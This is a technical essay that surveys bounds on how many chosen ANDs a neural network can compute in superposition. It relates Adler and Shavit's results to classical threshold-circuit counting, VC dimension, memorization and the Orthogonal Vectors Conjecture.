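
Each feature has a code, a random set of neurons that includes each neuron with probability p. To store an input, the network adds 1 to every neuron in the code of each active feature. The stored vector is x = Cy, where y lists the m feature values and C is a compression matrix of 0s and 1s. A decompression matrix D approximately recovers y by averaging the neurons in each feature's code.

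The decompressed vector Dx has m entries, far more than the network has neurons, but the network never has to hold it. Suppose a matrix A reorders the features. The builder of the network multiplies C, A and D in advance and stores only the product CAD, a d × d matrix that turns the code for y into approximately the code for the reordered features.

The noise in this step determines the width. Each active feature adds about p to the reading of an inactive feature, because the two codes share on average a fraction p of the inactive feature's neurons. Each neuron in the new code adds up about mp readings, so its total noise is about kmp². Two further ReLU layers can remove the noise by setting all values below 1/4 to 0 and all values above 3/4 to 1, but only if the noise stays below 1/4. For fixed k, this limits p to about 1/√m. A code has about pd neurons, and it needs at least on the order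 of log m for its average to be reliable. Together these conditions give a width of order √m log m.

With a million features, two of them active, p = 1/4,000 gives an average noise of 1/8. If each code has 20 neurons, the layer needs 80,000. This is about 37 times the lower bound for one layer with 4-bit weights, but only about a twelfth of the million neurons needed to give each feature its own.

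To compute ANDs, the network gives each listed pair of features a random set of neurons, called its output channel. Every neuron in the channel receives both features' readings with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it computes ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), which is the AND. The next matrix averages each channel and writes the result in a new random code for the next layer. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found similar channels in small trained networks. In one network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons, the two features of each AND had nearly identical weights into every neuron that counted towards a positive answer.

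In an appendix, Hänni and colleagues independently use a similar technique for chosen pairs, but their channels have about √d neurons each, while Adler and Shavit's have about log m′. When channels are longer, each neuron belongs to more channels, so it receives input from more features and collects more interference. This is why the width of Hänni and colleagues' layers for chosen gates grows as m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, rather than √m.

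### Features that appear in many ANDs

Output channels stop working when a feature appears in too many of the listed ANDs. A feature that appears in t ANDs feeds t channels, or about t log m′ neurons. Two active features from different ANDs then share about t² log² m′/d neurons by chance, and each of these neurons fires when it should not. With d = √m′ log m′, the number of false firings is about t² log m′/√m′. The network can tolerate fewer than log m′ false firings, and the number stays below that as long as t is at most m′^(1/4).

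Adler and Shavit therefore call a feature light if it appears in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs and heavy otherwise. For a million ANDs, the boundary is at about 32. The network handles three groups of ANDs separately:

- **Two light features.** Each AND has its own output channel.
- **Two heavy features.** The list has only 2m′ places, so at most 2m′^(3/4) features can be heavy. Each has a single random code that includes each neuron with probability m′^(−1/4), and the network reads an AND from the neurons that two codes share. This is the random-subset design for universal AND, applied to a small group of features.
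- **One light and one heavy feature.** The network sends the light feature to some of the neurons in the heavy feature's code. If the heavy feature appears in more than √m′ ANDs, too many light features would crowd into that code, so the network stores such features on separate neurons and gives them much larger codes.

These very heavy features cause a further problem when two of them are active at once, because a constant fraction of the neurons in their part of the layer then fires. An extra neuron detects this and switches off every AND of a light and a very heavy feature. If the two very heavy features are the only active ones, all of those ANDs are false, so switching them off causes no errors. If a light feature is also active, some of them may be true, and the network gets those wrong. This is why the main theorem assumes k = 2.

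For larger k, Adler and Shavit use many copies of the network, arranged in pairs, and send each feature at random to one copy in each pair. In any pair, the probability that two given active features share a copy with no other active feature is 1/2^(k−1). For this to happen in at least one pair for every possible combination, the number of copies must grow as k2^k log m. For 10,000 features and k = 3, about 190 copies are needed, each with about a quarter of the ANDs. If the hidden constant in √m′ log m′ is 1 and the list has a million ANDs, the copies have about 1.7 million neurons in total, or more than one per AND. At k = 10, the number of copies exceeds 80,000.

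The copies may not always be necessary. Adler and Shavit note that most other parts of the construction work for any constant k. Some limit on k is probably unavoidable, because without one, even slight superposition in a single layer would refute a well-known conjecture in complexity theory.

The codes are random, but the builder can test the finished network on every pair of active features and draw new codes if any test fails. Once every test passes, the network's outputs are always exact, so no error builds up across a chain of such networks.

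The construction also needs little precision. Each weight is a fixed number times the count of features that link two neurons, and this count is usually very small. A variable-length code can store each weight in a constant number of bits on average, while a standard number format needs on the order of log log m′ bits. The network has O(m′ log² m′) weights, so with the variable-length code its memory is within a factor of about log m′ of the lower bound, and its width is within a factor of √log m′.

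### Why does universal AND need fewer neurons?

These results seem to conflict with those for universal AND. For a million features with at most two active, about 42,000 ReLUs are enough to make all 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs readable to within 0.2. By the inequality, a single layer with 4-bit weights would need about 2.2 million neurons to output the same number of ANDs in any requested order.

One possible explanation is that Adler and Shavit require exact outputs, while Hänni and colleagues allow an error of ε. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, distinguish between reproducing the features' values and identifying which features are active. When features outnumber neurons, no linear readout can reproduce all the values exactly, but comparing a linear readout with a threshold can still identify the active features exactly. Rounding any readout with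 ε below 1/2 gives exact answers, so Shi and colleagues conclude that exactness alone cannot explain the difference in width.

The two tasks differ in where the network records the order of the outputs. A universal AND layer has the same weights whatever order the user wants. A new order only rearranges the rows of the readout matrix, which has one row for each of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 42,000 entries in each row. This matrix has more than enough room for the roughly 1.9 × 10¹³ bits needed to specify an order, but it is not counted in the layer's width. In the chosen-AND task, the results have to arrive on d neurons in a code that the next layer can already use, so the d × d matrices have to hold the order.

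Li and colleagues have the readout units do all the computing, so their vector stores only the original features and needs on the order of k log m dimensions.

| Result | What can vary | Where the choice is recorded | Width for fixed k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, universal AND, separate inputs | nothing | readouts, not counted | log⁸ m/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, universal AND, superposed inputs | nothing | readouts, not counted | √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors |
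| Li and colleagues, all pairwise ANDs | nothing | one threshold unit per AND, not counted | log m |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits with m gates per layer | the gates in each layer | d × d matrices | m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors |
| Adler and Shavit, construction for k = 2 | the pairs and their order | d × d matrices | √m′ log m′ |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | the order | d × d matrices | √(m′ log m′) |

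In the first three rows, the number of ANDs, m′, is about m²/2, so even the width of √m is only about the fourth root of m′.

Newgas describes the readout in universal AND as a stand-in for later layers that use a large share of the ANDs. A later layer of width d can hold only part of such a readout. If a d × d matrix follows a universal AND layer and must output m′ of the ANDs in any requested order, the matrix must hold log₂(m′!) bits, and the lower bound applies again. Hänni and colleagues had already estimated, without proof, that a layer of width d can compute with about d² features, up to logarithmic factors, and called this the information-theoretic limit.

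### Does the bound apply to a trained network?

The theorem concerns a whole family of functions, whereas a trained network computes only one. Shi and colleagues stress that the theorem does not constrain any single specialised function. They also point out that the version that allows errors covers only the orders in the permutation code, and that the bound on width depends on the assumptions about depth and precision. Adler and Shavit present their result as a limit on how far developers can compress a model without losing accuracy. According to the survey, that conclusion would require evidence that the model's task and parameters meet the theorem's conditions.

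Adler and Shavit reply that developers design an architecture to implement a vast family of functions, and that training then picks one of them. The counting argument partly supports this reply. A layer of 2,000 neurons with 4-bit weights has 2^(16 million) possible settings, while a million ANDs have about 2^(18.5 million) possible orders, so the chance that such a layer can produce an order picked at random is below 2^(−2.4 million). A layer narrower than the bound can produce the required order only if that order has some regularity that suits the architecture. Nobody has shown whether the features in trained language models have enough of this regularity.

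Adler and Shavit also sketch how to extend the bound to language models. If the same architecture were trained on many different shuffles of a text of r words, and sufficiently different shuffles always led to clearly different functions, the model would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They do not prove this premise, and it fails when the text is large compared with the model. At roughly 10 bits per word, a text of 10 trillion words has about 2^(10¹⁴) distinct orders, but a trillion 16-bit parameters have only 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) settings, so vast numbers of different shuffles would have to produce exactly the same model.

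## Was the square-root bound already known?

Since the 1960s, theorists have counted the functions that networks of threshold gates can compute, and several of their results contain the same square root as Adler and Shavit's bound, for the same reason. Adler and Shavit present their bound as the first subexponential limit on how many features a network can compute. They argue that d neurons can store exponentially many features, and that no earlier result ruled out computing that many in superposition.

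### Why complexity classes are too coarse

The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of input bits. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes TC⁰ as the usual rough model of a neural network. The class allows a different circuit for each input length and does not require a single procedure for building them all. The post likens a model's trained weights to a custom-built circuit of this kind.

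Membership in TC⁰ cannot show whether superposition helps with the chosen-AND task. A circuit with one gate for each of the m′ ANDs and a network with about √m′ neurons both have polynomial size, so the task is in TC⁰ with or without superposition.

Comparisons that ignore polynomial overhead hide other large savings too. A sigmoid unit outputs a graded value between 0 and 1 instead of a single bit. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) shows that three layers of sigmoids can compute the parity of n bits with a number of wires proportional to n. One unit takes all the bits as input and outputs a value that encodes how many of them are 1, and the units in the next layer take only that value as input. Constant-depth threshold circuits need at least n^(1+α) wires, for some positive α that depends on the depth. Yet if the weights have polynomial size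 and the outputs for 0 and 1 stay clearly apart, sigmoid and threshold circuits of the same depth can simulate each other with polynomial overhead. A square-root saving is therefore visible only if we count gates and weights directly.

### Square roots in threshold circuits

Shannon's counting argument shows that most functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates if every gate has two inputs. For threshold gates, the argument gives a much smaller number. The table of a Boolean function has 2ⁿ output values, so a type of circuit that can compute any such function must allow descriptions of about 2ⁿ bits. In a circuit with s gates, a two-input gate takes only about 2 log₂ s bits to describe, enough to name its two inputs. A threshold gate can have every earlier gate as an input, each with its own weight, so s gates can have on the order of s² weights. If every weight is +1 or −1, each takes one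 bit, so s² must be at least about 2ⁿ, and s at least about √(2ⁿ).

Allowing arbitrary real weights lowers this only to √(2ⁿ/n). Eduard Nechiporuk and Oleg Lupanov showed how to build circuits of this size for every function in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s. Horne and Hush (1993), in *Bounds on the Complexity of Recurrent Neural Network Implementations of Finite State Machines*, restate Lupanov's result for functions with several outputs and give their own results for restricted gates. In the table, the third column sets all constant factors to 1, and the last entry assumes log y is small compared with n.

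| Type of gate | Gates for the hardest function of n bits | Value for n = 30 | Gates with y outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| two inputs | 2ⁿ/n | 36 million | y2ⁿ/(n + log y) |
| threshold, weights ±1 | √(2ⁿ) | 33,000 | √(y2ⁿ) |
| threshold, real weights | √(2ⁿ/n) | 6,000 | √(y2ⁿ/n) |

A function with n inputs and y outputs has a truth table of y2ⁿ bits. With weights of ±1, the number of gates is therefore about the square root of the number of bits in the table. Specifying an ordered list of m′ ANDs takes at least about m′ log m′ bits. Replacing y2ⁿ with this number gives √(m′ log m′), which is Adler and Shavit's lower bound.

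The square root appears only if the description is stored in the weights. The Selection function takes an n-bit table and an address, and returns the table entry at that address. If the table is fixed and stored in the weights, Lupanov's circuits can look up any entry with about √(n/log n) threshold gates. If the table is part of the input, threshold circuits need at least on the order of n/log n gates, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*. Each gate can then read every bit of the table, but only as one weighted sum, which just shifts the gate's threshold. The table can therefore influence s gates through only s numbers, whereas a fixed table can be spread over s² weights.

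### Finite-state machines

The earlier results closest to the superposition bound are about finite-state machines. A machine with m states reads a bit at each step, moves to a new state and outputs a bit. A recurrent network, which feeds its outputs back in at the next step, can simulate such a machine. Since d threshold gates have 2^d possible settings, log₂ m gates are enough to store the current state, so one might hope for a network with exponentially fewer gates than the machine has states.

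Alon, Dewdney and Ott (1991), in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets*, used a counting argument to show that this is impossible in general, because some machines with m states need at least on the order of (m log m)^(1/3) neurons. Horne and Hush report that the same paper raises the bound to √(m log m) if the weights come from a fixed finite set. The exponential gap between storing a state and computing the next one had therefore been published by 1991.

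The count is almost the same as for chosen ANDs. There are at least (2m)^m different machines with m states, so a network that can imitate any machine with a million states needs at least 20.9 million bits of parameters, compared with 18.5 million for a network that can output a million ANDs in any order.

Horne and Hush also built networks that match the bounds, with on the order of √(m log m) gates for weights of ±1 and √m for unrestricted weights. They were struck by how little the extra precision reduces the number of gates. The two counts differ by a factor of √(log₂ m), which is only 8 even for a machine with 18 × 10¹⁸ states.

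They stored the state as a binary number on log₂ m gates and left open whether a sparser code could reduce the total number of gates. In 1995, Piotr Indyk used a sparser code that, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, encodes each state by four active entries. His construction uses on the order of √m gates to imitate any machine that reads bits, which he proved is the minimum. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) cites his lower bound as the reason recurrent networks cannot, in general, compress such machines exponentially.

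Indyk's result covers the simplest case of Neural Permutation, Adler and Shavit's reordering task. If only one feature can be active at a time, the features act as the states of a machine, and the requested order specifies which state follows each one. There are more states than gates, and the output of each step is the input to the next. Superposition adds difficulty once two features are active, because their codes can interfere.

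### A million pairs with 3,000 gates

A network in Maass (1994), *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, comes closer to the chosen-AND task, because exactly two of its inputs are active at a time. The inputs form two groups of n, with one active input in each. When input p is active in the first group and input q in the second, the network has to switch on the output to which the q-th of n permutations sends item p.

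The network has an adjustable weight for each output i and each permutation q, set to the number of the item that q sends to i. When input q is active, output i receives this weight. One threshold gate switches on if the weight is at least p, another if it is at most p, and the output switches on if both gates do. For example, if permutation 3 sends item 5 to output 2, the weight from input 3 to output 2 is 5, and output 2 responds to input 3 only when item 5 is also active.

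With n = 1,000, the network can apply any 1,000 permutations of 1,000 items, using 3,000 gates and a million adjustable whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. Specifying the permutations takes about 8.5 million bits, so each number, which takes 10 bits to write down, holds about 8.5 bits of useful information.

Each output here is an OR of 1,000 ANDs, and each AND pairs an input from the first group with one from the second. The network detects a million pairs, and the user can choose which output each pair activates, subject to the permutation rule. The square-root saving is the same as in the chosen-AND task, and it also depends on sparse inputs, since the comparison with p makes sense only if one input is active in each group. But the network merges the million ANDs into 1,000 outputs, and each of its 2,000 input features has its own neuron.

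### How much can a real-valued weight hold?

Adler and Shavit convert a bound on bits into a bound on neurons by assuming a fixed number of bits per weight. Without such an assumption, whether the conversion works depends on the activation function. With the right w, a single neuron that computes sin(wx) can produce any pattern of positive and negative outputs on any finite number of suitably placed inputs, so one real weight could store a list of any length.

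Threshold gates cannot use precision in this way. If a gate has r weights and a finite set S of possible inputs, each input defines a boundary in the space of weight settings where the gate's output for that input changes. These |S| boundaries divide the space into a limited number of regions, and all settings within a region compute the same function. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, use a classical form of this argument to show that the gate can compute at most |S|^r functions on S, provided that r is at least 4. So the choice of function encodes at most log₂|S| bits per weight, however precise the weights are. The limit extends to layered networks, because a later layer receives at most |S| different activation vectors.

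The bound for chosen ANDs uses a set of m′ test inputs, one for each listed pair. A threshold network with W weights that can output the ANDs in any order must therefore satisfy

W · log₂ m′ ≥ log₂(m′!).

For a million ANDs, this requires at least 928,000 weights, or a width of 963 if they form one square matrix. With 4 bits per weight, the minimum width is about 2,150. In general, removing the limit on precision lowers the bound from order √(m′ log m′) to order √m′.

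This argument depends on the limited number of test inputs. If all 2^d binary inputs are possible, a threshold gate with d inputs can compute about 2^(d²) functions, so each weight is worth about d bits and a layer of d gates about d³ bits. This is why the 1991 bound for finite-state machines has a cube root. A layer of 1,000 gates has a capacity of up to about a billion bits on all binary inputs, but at most 20 million bits on a million test inputs.

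Baldi and Vershynin define the capacity of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, and interpret it as a limit on how much information training can store in the weights. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function always give the same outputs, so extra digits that don't change the function store no useful information. Adler and Shavit use the same idea when they model an architecture that receives its task as a parameter string.

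ReLUs need a longer argument because they pass graded values to the next layer. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum developed the necessary method in 1995, using a 1968 theorem by Hugh Warren. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns that a set of polynomials can produce. If M polynomials have W variables and degree at most D, they can produce at most (cDM/W)^W patterns of signs, where c is a constant and M is at least W. The argument for a ReLU network of width d and depth L goes as follows:

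1. Fix the m′ test inputs and treat the W weights and biases as variables. The weighted sum that a first-layer neuron receives on a given input is then a polynomial of degree 1 in these variables.
2. Suppose we know the signs of all the first-layer sums. Each ReLU then outputs either 0 or its sum, so the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree at most 2. In the same way, the sums in layer ℓ have degree at most ℓ.
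3. Each layer has about m′d such polynomials. Since W is at least d, Warren's theorem allows each layer to multiply the number of possible sign patterns by at most (cLm′)^W.
4. Comparing the outputs with 1/2 adds one more round of the same kind. The network can therefore compute at most about (cLm′)^(W(L+1)) functions on the test inputs.

This number must be at least m′!. If L is constant, the logarithms of this number and of m′! both contain a factor of about log m′, which cancels, so W must be at least of order m′. For constant-depth ReLU networks too, then, arbitrary precision reduces the parameter count by only a logarithmic factor.

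### Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

Goldberg and Jerrum wanted to bound a network's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the network can assign 0s and 1s in every possible way by changing its weights. Learning theorists use it to estimate how many training examples a network needs.

A single threshold gate with w weights has VC dimension w + 1, and many researchers expected a network's VC dimension to be at most the sum of its gates' VC dimensions. Maass disproved this by extending the permutation network above to construct threshold networks with w weights and VC dimension of order w log w. Thomas Cover had shown in 1964 that no threshold network can exceed this order. For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2019 that the largest VC dimension is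 between order WL log(W/L) and order WL log W.

Adler and Shavit point out that such results do not directly limit the chosen-AND task, because a list of ANDs cannot produce an arbitrary relationship between inputs and outputs. One extra neuron removes this obstacle. Suppose half of the m′ listed pairs serve as test inputs, each with an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. The list can place the ANDs of pairs labelled 1 in the first half of the output positions and those of pairs labelled 0 in the second half, with the other pairs filling the remaining places. A neuron that sums the first half of the outputs then gives the right label for every test input. Since the labels are arbitrary, a network that can output the ANDs in any order has, with this extra neuron, a VC dimension of at least m′/2.

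The 2019 upper bound then implies that a ReLU network of constant depth needs at least on the order of m′/log m′ parameters. Its width must therefore be at least of order √(m′/log m′). This is smaller than Adler and Shavit's bound by a factor of log m′, but it still rules out computing exponentially many features. For threshold networks, Cover's 1964 bound gives the same lower bound on parameters at any depth.

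The known limits for sigmoids are weaker. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites a VC dimension bound of order s²p² for networks with s gates and p adjustable parameters. A network with a constant number of layers of width d has order d gates and d² parameters, so by the same argument it can compute at most order d⁶ chosen ANDs. This bound is probably far from tight, but it is polynomial and follows from 1990s mathematics.

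These differences between activation functions don't affect Adler and Shavit's count, because it measures parameters in bits, and using a sine neuron doesn't get around that measure. Counting bits is also more natural for models that store each weight in 16 bits or fewer. But the claim to the first subexponential bound holds only within research on superposition, where Hänni and colleagues had given an estimate but no proof.

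### Packing many bits into one weight

The factor L in the bound for ReLU networks reflects a real ability of deep networks. A ReLU network can compute Selection on a table of n bits with on the order of √n gates, far fewer than the n/log n that threshold gates need. If the constants are 1, a table of a million bits takes about 1,000 ReLU gates or 50,000 threshold gates.

The saving comes from storing many bits as the digits of one number. The network divides the table into √n blocks and turns each block into a number with √n binary digits, using a sum weighted by powers of 2. About √n gates pick out the number for the right block, and about √n more read the right digit. To read the digits, the network scales the number to lie between 0 and 1 and checks whether it is at least 1/2. If so, the first digit is 1. The network then subtracts that digit's contribution and doubles the remainder,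 which brings the next digit to the front. A threshold gate can't pass such a number along because it outputs only one bit.

Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir used this technique in 2022 to study memorization, in which a network must reproduce the labels of N given examples. The labels can be arbitrary, so storing them takes about N bits if each label is one bit. They showed that a ReLU network needs only √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the examples are not too close together. The network maps each example to a single number, sorts these numbers into about √N groups, and stores each group's labels as the digits of one weight. A million examples would take roughly 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits each. The network is very narrow and has about √N layers because it reads the digits one after another.

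This is the best possible result up to logarithmic factors. A network can't have more layers than parameters, so the 2019 bound on the VC dimension is at most of order W² log W, and W must be at least about √N. Vardi and colleagues also proved that any network with far fewer than N parameters needs such long weights. The total number of bits stays near N, so memorization has the same bit budget as the other tasks, with the bits divided among fewer weights.

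Adler and Shavit considered using a memorization network for their task and found it inefficient. Such a network has to treat every admissible input as a separate example, and it reserves space for arbitrary labels. With 10,000 features and exactly two active, there are about 50 million inputs. If the network has to output a million ANDs, the label for each input is the position of the AND that is true, or "none". At about 20 bits each, the labels take about a billion bits, while the list of ANDs takes 25.6 million. With three active features there are 167 billion inputs, but the list of ANDs stays the same length.

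They put the general cost at about m^(k/2) neurons and m^k bits, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 2, this is about m neurons, compared with √m′ log m′ in their own construction. Their construction is much smaller when the number of ANDs is similar to the number of features. If m and m′ are both 10,000 and all hidden constants are 1, it uses about 1,300 neurons. As the list of ANDs approaches the complete set of pairs, √m′ becomes proportional to m, and the two estimates differ only by logarithmic factors.

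### Packing whole networks into a larger one

The parameter budget also applies to tasks more complicated than AND. Suppose one large network must compute the outputs of T small networks, at most k of which receive a non-zero input at any time. If each small network has P parameters and tolerates a little noise, a large network with kTP parameters is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The estimate follows from adding up the interference in one layer. Each small network has h neurons per layer and passes a vector with v entries between layers. The large network has H neurons per layer and passes a vector with V entries.

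- The large network gives each small network a random subspace of its V-dimensional vector. An active small network then disturbs the readings of another by about √(v/V).
- It represents each small neuron by about log H of its own neurons, so that a few clashes do no harm. Each large neuron therefore serves about Th log H/H small neurons.
- Each of these small neurons brings in noise from k active networks. Since the signs are random, the squares add up, and the total squared noise is about k · (v/V) · (Th log H/H).

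To keep the noise small, HV must exceed kT · hv by a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on how much noise is tolerable. HV and hv are proportional to the parameters per layer in the large and small networks, so the large network needs about kTP parameters in total. Over many layers, the noise in this simple design grows too quickly, so a deep network seems to need a different way of embedding the small ones.

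A counting argument shows that the large network can't be much smaller. If the small networks can be chosen freely and different weights give different functions, describing them takes as many bits as storing TP weights, so a large network of the same precision needs about TP parameters. The construction uses about k times that many, up to logarithmic factors. An AND gate is a small network with only a few parameters, so for m′ ANDs and constant k, the construction uses about m′ parameters and has width about √m′, again up to logarithmic factors.

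### What was new in 2024

Adler and Shavit's lower bound is an old observation, that d neurons have d² connections in which to store a description, applied to a new family of functions. A reader of the 1991 and 1993 papers on finite-state machines could have derived the bound in a few lines once someone had stated the task. The task, computing a chosen list of ANDs whose inputs and outputs both share neurons, does not appear in those papers. There was no reason to pose it there, since it comes from observations of trained networks.

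The version that allows errors is new as a theorem about permutations, but complexity theorists had counted approximate solutions before. For example, Kane and Williams used a function for which, given any sufficiently small collection of circuits, there is some setting of the table that none of them noticeably correlates with. Adler and Shavit use permutation codes to adapt this kind of reasoning to networks that may be wrong on a fixed share of the listed pairs.

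Adler and Shavit's construction draws less on earlier work. Lupanov's circuits and the finite-state machines look up one entry at a time, so they never have to separate two codes added together. Adapting them to two active features would require converting the combined activations into a code for the pair, then handling all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Adler and Shavit's network works on the combined codes directly and returns its results in the same form. It still exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √(log m′), whereas the older constructions for finite-state machines match their bounds up to a constant factor.

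## What does the sparsity assumption buy?

Adler and Shavit compute m′ chosen ANDs with about √m′ neurons, but their main theorem allows only two active features at a time. The other superposition constructions also limit the number of active features to some k. We can find out how much of the saving comes from this limit by removing it and counting the neurons the same tasks then need.

### Reading ANDs from dense inputs

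Inputs are dense if any number of features can be active at once. Suppose that no feature appears in more than one of the m′ listed pairs, so the ANDs can take any of 2^m′ combinations of values, and that the next layer reads each AND by comparing a weighted sum of the d activations with a threshold. Linear separability requires only that such a reading be possible.

Each of these readouts cuts the d-dimensional space of activation vectors along a hyperplane. Together, m′ hyperplanes divide the space into at most

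C(m′, 0) + C(m′, 1) + … + C(m′, d)

regions, where C(m′, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m′. Inputs with different answers must land in different regions. If d is smaller than m′, there are fewer than 2^m′ regions, so the layer must give a wrong answer on some input. Two neurons can't carry three ANDs, for example, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, while three ANDs have eight combinations of values.

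On dense inputs, then, a layer needs at least m′ neurons to make these ANDs readable, and one neuron per AND is enough. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes the activations, so more layers or a different activation function would not lower this minimum. The same argument shows that a layer needs at least m neurons to store m dense features in readable form, because the features have 2^m combinations of values.

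If at most k features are active, this argument gives only a very weak lower bound. At most k/2 of the ANDs can then be true, so the same count requires only about k/2 neurons, or k for storage.

Adler and Shavit mention another limit for dense inputs, which they credit to a February 2025 personal communication from Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT. Computing the chosen ANDs in one layer with o(m′/log m′) neurons, a number that grows more slowly than m′/log m′, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. If later layers read every AND with a threshold, counting regions already rules out such a layer without any conjecture. Williams's limit is more useful for a layer that only has to reveal whether any of the listed ANDs is true, because that takes a single readout, whose one hyperplane gives only two regions to count.

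This simpler question is called disjointness. The first features of the listed pairs form a bit string x, and the second features form a bit string y. The strings are disjoint if no position holds a 1 in both, which happens exactly when all the ANDs are false.

### How a small sum of gates would speed up a search

The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide whether a collection of n ℓ-bit vectors contains two that are disjoint. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture (OVC) is that no algorithm does much better once the vectors are moderately long. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps when ℓ = c log n. The best algorithm cited in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2024) takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so the exponent approaches 2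 as c grows. OVC implies lower bounds on the time needed for many practical problems, such as finding the smallest number of edits that turn one text into another.

Williams's paper connects this problem to circuits through equality matrices. In an equality matrix, every row and every column has a label, and an entry is 1 if its row and column have the same label and 0 otherwise. Now take the table that records, for every pair of ℓ-bit vectors, whether they are disjoint, and suppose that it is a weighted sum of r equality matrices. This leads to a fast algorithm:

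1. The number of disjoint pairs in a collection is the same weighted sum of r simpler counts. Each one counts the pairs whose labels match in one of the equality matrices.
2. Sorting the labels puts equal ones next to each other, so each count takes about n log n steps instead of n².
3. If r grows more slowly than every exponential function of ℓ, then for ℓ = c log n it is eventually smaller than n^ε for any ε > 0. The whole algorithm then takes about n^(1+ε) steps, which contradicts OVC.

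A short sum might exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Williams avoids this problem by searching only for sums that work on short blocks of fixed length. Two long vectors are disjoint if all their corresponding blocks are, so the table for long vectors is a product of tables for blocks. Multiplying out the block sums gives a sum of equality matrices whose labels combine the old ones. A sum of r matrices for blocks of b bits therefore yields a sum of r^(ℓ/b) matrices for ℓ bits.

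This method already works on a small scale. A computer search found five equality matrices that add up to the table for 5-bit blocks, so the table for ℓ-bit vectors can be written as a sum of 5^(ℓ/5), or about 1.38^ℓ, such matrices. To compare two collections of a million 30-bit vectors each, the algorithm sorts two million labels 15,625 times instead of checking 10¹² pairs.

### From a layer of neurons to a sum

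An exact threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs equals its threshold. If the gate takes both x and y as input, it compares a number computed from x with a number computed from y, so the table of its outputs is an equality matrix.

Adler and Shavit do not include a proof of the remark about OVC. For threshold gates, we can reconstruct one from two facts that Williams (2018), in *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions*, credits to Kristoffer Hansen and Vladimir Podolskii:

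- An ordinary threshold gate is a sum of polynomially many exact threshold gates, at most one of which outputs 1 on any input.
- The AND of several exact threshold gates is itself an exact threshold gate. To build it, multiply their weighted sums by very different factors and add them, so that the total is right only if every part is.

A layer of d threshold gates has at most 2^d output patterns. If the pattern determines whether x and y are disjoint, then disjointness is a sum of detectors, one for each pattern that indicates "disjoint". Each detector is an AND of d threshold gates, some of them negated. Replacing each gate by its sum of exact gates and multiplying out gives 2^(O(d log m′)) exact gates in total. If d is o(m′/log m′), the total is 2^(o(m′)), and the sorting algorithm refutes OVC.

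The argument also covers a ReLU layer whose outputs are weighted sums. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the sum of all the ANDs is a weighted sum of the input bits, so one more threshold gate can test whether it is zero.

Yet known results on communication rule out such narrow layers even without assuming OVC. Suppose one person holds x and another holds y, and they may only ask whether a number computed from x equals a number computed from y. Williams's 2024 paper cites a 2019 proof that they need on the order of m′ such questions to decide disjointness. A threshold gate tests whether one person's number is at least as large as the other's. Both can be whole numbers with O(m′ log m′) digits, so the two people can compare them with O(log m′) equality questions, using binary search to find the first digit that differs. They can therefore evaluate a layer of d threshold gates with O(d log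 m′) questions, so d must be at least of order m′/log m′.

This gives the limit in Adler and Shavit's remark without relying on any conjecture. Superposition in one layer therefore requires some restriction on active features, even if the layer only has to show whether any AND is true. OVC, if true, would extend the limit to much larger circuits, since no sum of 2^(o(ℓ)) threshold gates could compute disjointness on all pairs of ℓ-bit vectors. Williams shows that the same would hold for the inner product modulo 2, which is 1 when the number of true ANDs is odd.

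### The conjecture after October 2026

Much of the evidence for OVC came from a conjecture about satisfiability, the problem of finding values for n variables that meet a list of conditions. In k-SAT, each condition involves at most k variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that, as k grows, no algorithm for k-SAT stays substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings. SETH implies OVC because a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast one for satisfiability. In 2024 Williams called this implication a major piece of evidence for OVC.

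*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that on October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced AI-written refutations of the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that even 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's proof has a public version for the proof checker Lean (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Since SETH implies ETH, a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH. The practical effect is small for now, because Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only when there are more than 10^10000 variables.

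These refutations do not refute OVC. SETH implies OVC, but a fast algorithm for satisfiability does not provide a fast one for Orthogonal Vectors. Another reason to believe OVC is that a faster algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would also speed up some apparently harder problems, such as finding the two vectors with the smallest inner product. Kane and Williams provide further support in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture for Branching Programs and Formulas*, where they prove versions of the conjecture for two restricted models of computation.

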